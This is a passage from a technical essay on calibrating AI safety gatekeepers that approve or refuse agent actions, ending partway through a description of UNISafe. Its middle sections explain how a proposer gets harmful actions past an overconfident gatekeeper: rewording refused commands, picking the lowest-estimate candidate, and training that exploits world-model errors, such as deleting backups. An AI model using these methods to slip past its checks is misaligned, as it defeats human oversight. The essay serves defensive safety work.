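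Suppose that, for the same 10,000 actions, a harm is 19 times as bad as losing a good action. If the rule is to approve everything, the gatekeeper correctly predicts 100 harms and a loss of 1,900, so it passes. If the rule is instead to refuse the 100 novel actions, the gatekeeper predicts 99 harms and 99 good actions lost, for a loss of 1,980. It therefore rates this rule as worse than approving everything. But the rule would actually allow 80 harms and lose 80 good actions, for a loss of 1,600.

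The result of a decision calibration test depends on which decision rules the test includes. A gatekeeper tested only on the rule it already uses can pass even if it wrongly rates a much better rule as worse. To be informative, the test should include alternatives that somebody might realistically adopt, such as refusing every novel action or every action that touches a backup.

### How many harmless trials are enough

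All these comparisons need harms to count, and serious harms are rare. Suppose n independent trials of a kind of action produce no harm. If the true risk were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the risk:

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three.

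Moderate limits take a manageable number of trials to certify. Showing that a risk is below 5% takes 59 harmless trials, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. But an agent that issues 1,000 commands needs a risk of about one in 10,000 per command to keep its overall chance of causing harm below 10%, and certifying that takes about 30,000 harmless trials. If one trial causes harm, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

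The trials also have to be independent and drawn from the situations in which the gatekeeper will work, so logs from test servers may not count. The requirement applies to each group separately. Even if all 100 novel actions had been harmless, the upper bound on their risk would have been 3%, which is too high to confirm the gatekeeper's prediction of 1%.

### Recalibration, and what happens when the data change

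When enough outcomes are available, engineers can correct a miscalibrated model without retraining it. The best-known method is temperature scaling. For a single event, a network normally computes a score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides z by a number T before the conversion. Engineers choose the T that gives the best log score on held-out data.

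With T = 2, a predicted risk of 0.001 becomes about 0.03, and a predicted risk of 0.005 becomes about 0.066, which puts the second action above a limit of 0.05. Changing T alone can therefore change many verdicts, but it doesn't change the order of the actions by risk, so it can't make the gatekeeper rank a novel action as riskier than a familiar one if it didn't before.

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling. They found that the networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, and mostly overconfident. One cause was that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. During part of one network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log score on those images got worse. Temperature scaling largely corrected the miscalibration.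 For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data all came from the same distribution. Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption two years later. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the test images. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low for weak distortions, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones to simulate change. On this model, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Predictions averaged over several separately trained networks also got worse as the data changed, but generally by less.

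Recent work still finds that temperature scaling improves calibration on unchanged data but fails on changed data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it cut the ECE of a standard image network from 4.2% to 1.1% on unchanged data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean pictures, the average ECE was below 0.04. Under moderately heavy cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

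Lehmann and colleagues also found that which encoder was best calibrated on clean pictures barely predicted which would be best calibrated under cloud. Refusing to answer on the 10% of pictures with the least confident predictions improved accuracy on clean data but stopped helping as the cloud thickened. For the most overconfident encoders it made accuracy worse, because their errors were among their confident answers. The experiments used simulated corruption and a simple classifier on top of each frozen encoder, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

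Replacing the correction method helps in some conditions. In the same experiments, a classifier based on a Gaussian process, a method that models uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean pictures. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) changes the training instead and reports lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion. That improvement is relative, and a gatekeeper needs a measure of the absolute error in its own setting. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models and more pretraining data tend to improve calibration on unfamiliar data. The satellite results show that this tendency isn't reliable, since the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a larger ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs at every strength of every corruption.

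Temperature scaling fails here because the held-out data contain no clouds, so fitting T to them cannot produce a value suited to clouds. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) finds the same weakness in more elaborate versions of the method for networks that process graphs. These versions fit a separate temperature to each node, but they still use data from the old distribution.

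If engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can reweight the old data to match. Suppose half of next month's actions will be novel, up from 1%. If the rate of harm stays at 0.8% for familiar actions and 20% for novel ones, the average risk will be 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.20, or about 10%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states that reweighting requires the relation between a case and its outcome to stay the same, and the old data to cover every kind of case in the new setting. If the logs contained no novel actions, for example, engineers would have no novel cases to weight more heavily.

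### Testing the stated ignorance

Ordinary calibration tests the total risk a model predicts, not how the model divides its uncertainty between chance and ignorance. Action X, the restart, has a known risk of 5%, while action Y, the script, has a risk of either 0 or 10%. A gatekeeper that predicts 5% for many actions like X and many like Y is calibrated on both kinds, even if it misclassifies one kind as the other.

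Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, propose a test that does catch this mistake. Their predictor gives a mixture of possible risks. For the scripts, it might predict that half have a risk of 0 and half a risk of 0.10. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases that receive this prediction, half have a true risk of 0 and half a true risk of 0.10. They prove that the expected entropy of the prediction, the usual measure of chance, then equals the true average entropy over those cases. The rest of the predicted uncertainty matches how much the true risks differ. The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise, and engineers can apply the test even to a misspecified model.

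If each script runs once, 5% of the runs cause harm whether every script has a 5% risk or half have a 10% risk and the rest have none, so single runs cannot distinguish these possibilities. Running each script twice, independently, can distinguish them. Both runs cause harm for 25 scripts in 10,000 (0.05²) if every script has a 5% risk, and for 50 in 10,000 (0.5 × 0.10²) if half have a 10% risk.

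Running each script twice still can't distinguish some mixtures. If one script in 26 had a 30% risk and the rest had 4%, the average risk would again be 5%, and 50 scripts in 10,000 would again fail twice. A third run would distinguish this mixture from the first, because about 11 scripts in 10,000 would fail all three times, compared with about 5 in the first mixture. Ahdritz and colleagues show that, in general, k outcomes per case give good estimates of the first k moments of the mixture (the averages of the risk, its square and so on).

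The main obstacle is getting repeated outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest having several doctors read the same X-ray, but acknowledge that a patient's health outcome happens only once. A gatekeeper's engineers can reset a sandbox and rerun a script, but they can't delete a customer's live backup twice, and the sandbox may lack the feature that makes the real deletion dangerous.

### Conformal prediction

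Conformal prediction uses an unreliable model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction, without changing the model's probabilities. Suppose a world model predicts how many files a command will delete, and the gatekeeper should approve only commands that delete fewer than 500. The method has four steps.

1. Set aside n commands that played no part in training, say 99, and run them in a sandbox.
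2. Give each a score that measures how badly the model did. Here the score is the actual number of deleted files minus the predicted number.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate a, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(1 − a)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a = 0.05 and n = 99, this is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.
4. Add the threshold to each new prediction. If the threshold is 40 and the model predicts 200 deletions, the upper bound is 240 and the gatekeeper approves.

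Calibration guarantees that the actual number stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − a, or 95%. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces large scores and therefore a large margin. The only assumption is that the new command and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five.

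A smaller error rate needs more data. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 held-out commands. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score among them. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 9,999 commands that the engineers might have drawn. For the set they actually drew, there is about a 37% chance that the true error rate is above one in 10,000. The rule of three requires 30,000 trials because it reduces that chance to 5%.

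Exchangeability fails when the new commands come from a different source, when the server changes over time, or when a proposer searches for commands that the gatekeeper will approve. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests its method on languages and subjects that differ from its calibration data. The method still does fairly well, but the paper notes that its formal guarantee no longer holds. Exchangeability also fails within a single sequence of actions, because each step depends on the steps before it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore calibrates its robot's uncertainty threshold on whole trajectories.

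Even with exchangeable data, the 95% guarantee is an average over all commands. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 new commands are familiar and 100 are novel. If the bound fails for 400 of the familiar commands and all of the novel ones, it has failed for 500 in total, exactly the 5% allowed. The guarantee also covers proposed commands as a whole and may not hold among those the gatekeeper approves, because commands whose deletions the model badly underestimates are especially likely to be approved.

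Engineers can compute a separate threshold for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. At an error rate of 5%, the novel group needs at least 19 held-out commands, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the largest of their scores. The held-out commands must be exchangeable with future novel commands, which is hard to justify when each command is novel in a different way.

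## Why overconfident gatekeepers approve harmful actions

A predicted risk can be low because the action is safe or because the model has underestimated it. A gatekeeper that approves every action with a predicted risk below its limit approves both kinds of action, so underestimates are more common among the actions it approves than among those it refuses. This happens even if the model overestimates risks as often as it underestimates them, and it gets worse when the proposer has many actions to choose from.

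### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value was overestimated. For a gatekeeper, the corresponding error is an underestimate of risk.

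Suppose an agent has twenty ways of doing a task, each with a true risk of 10%, and the limit is 5%. The gatekeeper should refuse them all. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A candidate passes if its error is below −5 points, or 1.25 standard deviations below zero, which happens about 11% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

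1 − (1 − 0.106)²⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Suppose an agent can choose among twenty actions, each with a 10% risk of harm, and the gatekeeper's risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 10 − 1.87 × 4, or about 2.5%. If the gatekeeper's limit is 5% and the agent submits the action with the lowest estimate, the gatekeeper will typically approve it even though its true risk is twice the limit.

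Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 and 1.54 standard deviations would give an average lowest estimate of 6.6% with three candidates and 3.8% with ten. Each further candidate lowers the average by less than the one before, but the chance that at least one passes keeps rising and is above 99% with fifty candidates.

The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on equal risks. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which applies to risks as follows. The chosen action, which has the lowest estimated risk, has an estimate at least as low as the truly safest action's and a true risk at least as high. The model therefore underestimates the chosen action's risk by at least as much as it underestimates the safest action's. The average error for the safest action is zero, so the average underestimate for the chosen action is zero or more.

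Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though less than the original paper stated. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. If the true risks are 6%, 10% and 14%, the safest action has the lowest estimate 73% of the time, but the lowest estimate is on average about 2 percentage points too low.

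Shared errors also reduce the effect. If the gatekeeper makes the same error about all twenty candidates, perhaps because they all depend on one assumption about the backups, they all pass or all fail, and the chance that any passes drops from 89% to 11%. The agent gains nothing from having more options because none looks safer than the others.

### Smith and Winkler's correction

The estimates in the example are unbiased, meaning that for any given true risk, they average out to that risk. But they are not calibrated, because 10% of the actions estimated at 3% cause harm. Smith and Winkler point out that a decision-maker knows the estimates and not the true values, in a passage quoted by a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about their paper. It is therefore more useful for the average true risk among actions with the same estimate to equal that estimate.

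Smith and Winkler obtain this property with Bayes' rule. The gatekeeper needs a prior for the true risks and a model of how accurate its estimates are. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the corrected estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

The correction pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisy estimates the most. Suppose the prior mean m is 10% and the prior standard deviation s is 4 points. A familiar action has an estimated risk of 4% with an error of 1 point, and a novel action has an estimated risk of 2% with an error of 6 points. The corrected risks are about 4.4% and 7.5%. The novel action looked safer before the correction, but after it the gatekeeper refuses the novel action and approves the familiar one.

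When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so someone who only wants to pick the best option would make the same choice with or without it. But a gatekeeper compares each risk with a fixed limit, so the correction can still change its verdicts.

If the prior and the error model are right, and the errors are independent, the gatekeeper doesn't need to account for how many candidates the agent tried. An estimate of 2.5% means the same whether the action was the best of three or three thousand, because the other estimates add no information about this action.

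The correction depends on the prior being right. In the original example, all twenty risks are exactly 10%, so the right prior has s = 0, and the correction moves every estimate to 10%. The gatekeeper then refuses all twenty actions. If it wrongly assumes that true risks vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, w is 0.8, and an estimate of 2.5% rises only to 4%, so the action still passes. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes falls only from 89% to about 70%.

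Ben-Haim objects to the correction by asking where the probability distributions come from, and several readers of the essay raise the same doubt. One reader mentions a partial answer, hierarchical modelling, which learns the prior from the estimates. In the example, the twenty estimates would have a spread of about 4 points, which is what the errors alone would produce. A gatekeeper that knew the size of its errors could infer that the true risks hardly differ. But it would need to see all twenty estimates, and if the agent chooses an action before submitting it, the gatekeeper sees only one.

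### How a proposer finds the model's errors

This kind of selection also happens when an agent keeps rewording a refused command until a version passes. If each rewording gets a new random error of the same typical size, a command with a true risk of 10% will pass after nine or ten attempts on average.

Training can search far more thoroughly. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent practises partly or entirely inside a learned world model, which predicts the next state and the reward for each action. Training makes actions with high predicted rewards more likely, even when those predictions are wrong. Researchers call the result model exploitation, in which the agent does well in the model by relying on the model's errors.

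An agent that practises cleaning up servers might earn reward for the disk space it frees and lose reward for predicted harm. Backups take up a lot of space, and the model's data includes few deletions that affected them, so the model may well underestimate the harm. Training would then move the agent towards deleting backups. This can happen even if the agent has no representation of the gatekeeper. An agent that intends to deceive the gatekeeper would be a separate problem.

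The errors that a search finds tend to come from regions where the model has little data. Suppose a model estimates the risk of each kind of action by the frequency of harm in its logs. It has 900 logs for each of ten familiar kinds and nine for each of ten rare kinds, and every kind has a true risk of 10%. For a familiar kind, the standard error is 1 percentage point, so an estimate below 5% is almost impossible. For a rare kind, the chance of finding no harm in nine logs is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one of the ten rare kinds shows no harm is about 99%. An agent looking for the lowest predicted risk will therefore nearly always choose a rare kind, with a predicted risk of zero.

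A neural network extrapolates from similar cases rather than simply counting logs. This helps if the rare cases really are similar, but can otherwise produce errors of any size. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note that errors also compound over long predictions, since each predicted state is the starting point for the next. In some image-based world models, they found that predicted rewards were too high when predictions drifted back to familiar states.

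A calibration test run before training can miss this overconfidence, because the trained agent may spend most of its time in situations that were rare in the test. Engineers therefore need to test the gatekeeper on the actions the trained agent submits, and repeat the test after each round of training.

### Missing outcomes

Retraining the gatekeeper on its own results may not correct these errors, because those results include only the outcomes of actions it approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty, with bail as its main example. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court if released.

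A gatekeeper can therefore keep overestimating a risk indefinitely, but it partly corrects underestimates as it observes harm. Suppose it puts the risk of a certain kind of action at 8% when the true risk is 2%. It refuses every such action, so it observes no outcomes and the estimate stays at 8%. For another kind, it estimates 3% when the true risk is 10%. It approves these actions and learns from the harm. If its initial estimate carries the weight of 100 earlier cases, it takes about 40 approvals and four harms to push the estimate above 5%. The gatekeeper then starts refusing, so the estimate stays just above 5%, still far below the true risk.

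Missing outcomes can also make a new gatekeeper overconfident from the start. Suppose human reviewers receive 1,000 deletion requests, of which 100 would destroy something valuable. The reviewers open each folder, catch 90 of the 100 and approve the remaining 910 requests. Ten of those cause harm, a rate of 1.1%. The logs contain the commands and outcomes of the approved requests, but not what the reviewers saw in the folders. A model trained on these logs will predict a risk of about 1% for deletions. If it replaces the reviewers, it will receive unfiltered requests, for which the risk is 10%.

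Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way to evaluate a new decision-maker even though the outcomes of refused cases are unknown. It relies on people who decide similar cases with different leniency. Suppose requests go to reviewers at random, and the most lenient approves 90% of them while a stricter one approves 70%. Engineers take the requests that the lenient reviewer approved, which have known outcomes, and let the new gatekeeper refuse more of them until it has approved 70% of all the requests that reviewer received. They can then compare its rate of harm with the stricter reviewer's. The method cannot evaluate a gatekeeper more lenient than the most lenient reviewer, or assess actions that every reviewer refuses.

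A sandbox can supply some of the missing outcomes if it contains whatever makes the real action dangerous. Another way to get them is to approve some actions that the gatekeeper would have refused, which is acceptable only where harm would be easy to repair. Bengio and colleagues look for guarantees that don't require such potentially harmful exploration. They also describe how the outcomes of approved actions can go missing if an agent reaches a state where harm has occurred but the record shows none. For example, a cleanup could delete the error logs along with the data.

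### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

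The driving software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of an object of that class and the object's earlier positions. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

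The woman was walking from the left towards the vehicle's lane. The recorded data show how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Conflict with the vehicle's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane | No |
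| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane | Partial, so the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Yes, and steering around her was no longer possible |

The software could detect her sideways movement only by comparing her positions over time, and it lost her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. For about four seconds, every path it predicted kept her out of the way.

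The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking. Yet operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for it. Its vehicles had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

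The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because the company was worried about false alarms and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. After the delay, even the hardest braking the system permitted could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow braking that hard just to soften an impact. So the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

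The sequence up to the 1.2-second mark resembles a gatekeeper's false approval. At each step, the software checked the vehicle's planned path against a prediction and found no conflict. It used one classification at a time, as the gatekeeper in the cleanup example used only hypothesis A. The repeated changes of classification were evidence that the software did not know what the object was. They removed the position history, which made its predictions worse, and the software did not become more cautious in response.

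The resemblance is only partial, because no separate component approved or refused the vehicle's plans, and the NTSB does not describe the system comparing a probability of harm with a limit. The closest thing to a gatekeeper was the one-second delay, which held back emergency braking that might have reduced the harm.

The prediction error was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed the company's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen its force. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system to prevent interference between the radars. In simulations run by Volvo, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants.

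After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and added jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. In the company's simulation of the same scene, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision. This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information to predict the pedestrian's path, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation, because engineers had already studied this accident.

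### What "it seemed safe at the time" can mean

After an accident, the people responsible often say that the action seemed safe at the time. They may be right, but a harmful action can seem safe for several reasons, which need different fixes.

Some harm is bad luck. The gatekeeper estimated the risk correctly, the risk was within the limit, and the harm happened anyway. The restart in an earlier example has a known risk of 5%, so one lost order doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. If people find the result unacceptable, they should lower the limit.

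Suppose a cloud provider changes what its deletion command does and tells no one. The gatekeeper could not have known about this change, but it may still have been overconfident if providers make unannounced changes fairly often and the risk it stated did not account for them.

The gatekeeper approved the cleanup command because its rule left out the two dangerous hypotheses, even though it had given them a combined probability of 0.1. Collecting more data would not have helped, so engineers would have to change how the gatekeeper uses the data it has.

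A gatekeeper can approve a harmful action because its model leaves out a relevant hypothesis, such as a nightly job that copies deletions to the backup. Its risk estimate can then be wrong even if every probability in the model follows correctly from the evidence. The solution is to extend the model and, in the meantime, allow for the chance that something else is missing.

The Tempe case combines the last two. The software had no hypothesis in which a person away from a crosswalk intended to cross, and it discarded positions that pointed to a crossing. Evidence of how common jaywalking was wasn't available to the software, but it was available to the operators, so the company could have added the missing hypothesis before the crash. Asking what evidence the operators had beforehand is a fairer test than asking whether the hypothesis seems obvious now, since nearly any cause seems obvious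 once an accident has revealed it.

### What a single harm proves

Knowing that an action ended badly makes it harder to judge the decision fairly. Baron and Hershey showed this in five studies with undergraduates, published in 1988 as *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died. They had the same information about the risks as the surgeon, so the outcome gave them no evidence about how good his reasoning was. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count agreed that they should not.

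A reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew is in a different position, because then the outcome is evidence about the decision. Suppose a gatekeeper predicts a 2% risk for an action, and a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is overconfident and the true risk is 10%. If the action causes harm, Bayes' rule raises the probability of overconfidence to

(0.1 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.36.

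The harm is a good reason to investigate, but the gatekeeper is still more likely to have been right about the risk.

The rest of the record can reverse even this conclusion. Suppose the gatekeeper approved 200 such actions and only one caused harm. We would expect four harms if the true risk were 2%, and twenty if it were 10%. The full record is therefore strong evidence against overconfidence, even though the harmful action looks damning on its own. Investigators usually examine a case because it went wrong, and that selection distorts their view much as choosing the lowest estimate distorts a prediction of risk.

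Outcome bias also protects bad decisions that end well, and a reviewer who looks only at accidents never sees them.

To tell bad luck from overconfidence, engineers need a record that the system writes before the outcome is known. For every proposal, including the refused ones, the record should contain the predicted risk, the limit and the verdict. It should also list the evidence the gatekeeper used, the hypotheses it consulted with their probabilities, and how many alternatives or earlier attempts the proposer had tried. The outcome is added later, or marked as unknown if the gatekeeper refused the action.

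With such a record, engineers can compare predicted and actual harms across groups of decisions. For example, they might investigate if 50 approvals, each with a predicted risk of 2%, lead to four or more harms. This would happen about 2% of the time if the prediction were right, and about 75% of the time if the true risk were 10%. Engineers can also check for the optimizer's curse by looking separately at actions that came from a long search. If it is at work, those actions will cause harm more often than predicted, even when the predictions for other actions are accurate.

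After an accident, investigators can use the stored evidence and hypotheses to tell which meaning of "it seemed safe" applies. In Tempe, the vehicle had recorded its classifications and predicted paths, so investigators could trace the prediction error to the discarded positions and the missing goal. They could also check the operator's statement that she had been using the vehicle's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

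## Ensembles and disagreement between models

A record of past decisions exposes overconfidence only after the gatekeeper has approved some harmful actions. To get a warning before approving one, the gatekeeper can compare the predictions of several models trained on the same data for the proposed action. The models should roughly agree if the data determine the answer. If their predictions are far apart, most of them must be wrong, and the gatekeeper has a reason not to rely on any of them.

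### How to build an ensemble

Suppose engineers want to predict how many files a cleanup command will delete. They train five neural networks of the same design separately on the same logs, starting each from different random weights. For every command, each network outputs a mean μ, its estimate of the number of deletions, and a variance σ², which describes how widely the actual numbers scatter around that estimate.

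Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum, over all logged commands, of

(y − μ)² / σ² + ln σ²,

where y is the actual number of deletions. The first term penalises errors, but less so when σ² is large. The second term stops the network from making σ² large everywhere. For an error of a given size, the sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The networks therefore learn large variances for commands whose effects vary a lot and small ones for commands whose effects are regular, so σ² is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

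Epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement between the networks. Suppose the logs contain thousands of commands on folders with fewer than 1,000 files, and none on larger folders. Training heavily penalises bad predictions for small folders, so all five networks learn nearly the same estimates for them. Training doesn't correct predictions for a folder with 50,000 files, so each network extrapolates differently, depending on its initial weights. One might predict 900 deletions, another 20,000 and a third 60,000.

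Networks can agree even when an outcome is random. If a command deletes 100 files half the time and 300 files the other half, every network with enough data will predict a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. Liu, Peng and colleagues therefore argue in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* that disagreement is a better guide to what an agent has yet to learn than prediction error, which stays high wherever outcomes are noisy. With little data, however, noise also makes the networks' estimates differ, so disagreement reflects noise as well as ignorance.

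The two kinds of uncertainty add up. For a prediction that averages over the ensemble,

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

For the command that deletes 100 or 300 files, the first term is 10,000 and the second is close to zero. For the folder with 50,000 files, the second term is very large.

Five members are a small sample of the hypotheses that fit the data. In the cleanup example, hypothesis C (the unset path variable) had a posterior of 0.02. Training only roughly draws members at random from the posterior, but even if it did so exactly, the chance that none of the five corresponded to C would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

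Other methods also aim for uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs and calculates an exact mean and variance for each prediction, but the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. In large networks, engineers have to approximate that distribution, for example with the Laplace method, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times on the same input, switches off a random selection of units each time, and measures how much the output varies. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 uncertainty measures for world models. In that comparison, dropout and the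 Laplace method each needed 20 passes through the network per prediction, while a deep ensemble took three times as much computation as the single model.

### Five predictions of one risk

Suppose the five members of an ensemble predict these probabilities of harm for the same action: 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40. A gatekeeper can summarise them in several ways:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.092 |
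| Median | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.154 |
| Maximum | 0.40 |
| Mutual information | 0.16 bits |

The mean treats the members as five equally probable hypotheses. With a limit of 0.05, a gatekeeper that uses the mean refuses the action. If the fifth member had predicted 0.15, the mean would have been 0.042 and the gatekeeper would have approved it. The median ignores the fifth member in both cases, much as the gatekeeper in the cleanup example ignored hypotheses B and C.

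The standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions measures disagreement, not risk. The predictions 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40 have a standard deviation of 0.154. So do 0.40, 0.39, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.01, although four of these five indicate serious danger. Five predictions of 0.40 have a standard deviation of zero. A gatekeeper therefore has to combine disagreement with the predicted risk, for example by adding one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.246 for the first set and 0.472 for the second.

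A gatekeeper that uses the maximum refuses an action whenever any member predicts a risk above the limit. Adding members can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a large ensemble can block many safe actions. If each member independently has a 2% chance of predicting a risk above the limit for a safe action, an ensemble of five blocks about 10% of safe actions and an ensemble of fifty blocks about 64%.

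Mutual information separates disagreement from chance, as it did for the restart and the new script. The averaged prediction has a total entropy of 0.44 bits, about 36% of which comes from differences between members. These measures indicate that the training data did not determine the answer, which is a good reason to look in the folder, but they don't show whether the fifth member is right.

### From deep ensembles to a halt state

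Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell for disagreement between separately trained models. That paper introduced deep ensembles. In 2018, Chua and colleagues applied the idea to world models in a method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). PETS simulates many possible futures for each plan, using different members of the ensemble, and chooses the plan with the highest average reward. Disagreement between members widens the range of futures, but PETS doesn't penalise it, so it can choose a plan with very uncertain consequences if the average reward is high.

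Two methods from 2020 count disagreement against an action. Both address offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out actions. Model exploitation is a particular problem there, because no new experience corrects the model's errors.

MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

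where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for a routine cleanup with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 10 points for deleting a backup with an uncertainty of 3. With λ = 2, the penalised rewards are 4.6 and 4, so the agent prefers the routine cleanup. But if the backup is bigger and deleting it earns 12 points, its penalised reward is 6, and the agent prefers to delete it. A large enough predicted reward can always outweigh the penalty.

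MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, sets a threshold for how much the models can disagree about a transition, which is a step from one state to the next under a given action. When they disagree by more than the threshold, MOReL replaces the predicted next state with a halt state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a low reward. With a threshold of 1, deleting the backup would lead to the halt state, and none of the rewards the model predicts for later steps would count.

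Sending an uncertain action to a halt state comes close to refusing it, but MOPO and MOReL use the uncertainty to train a policy and don't check the policy's actions afterwards. A gatekeeper has to screen actions while the proposer is working, even if it didn't help train the proposer.

### A filter that treats uncertainty as failure

UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, is a gatekeeper of this kind for robots. It screens actions from any source, whether a learned policy or a person with a remote control, and replaces any action it refuses with a safer one.

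UNISafe's world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state z a safety margin m(z) that is negative for failures, such as a fallen block.

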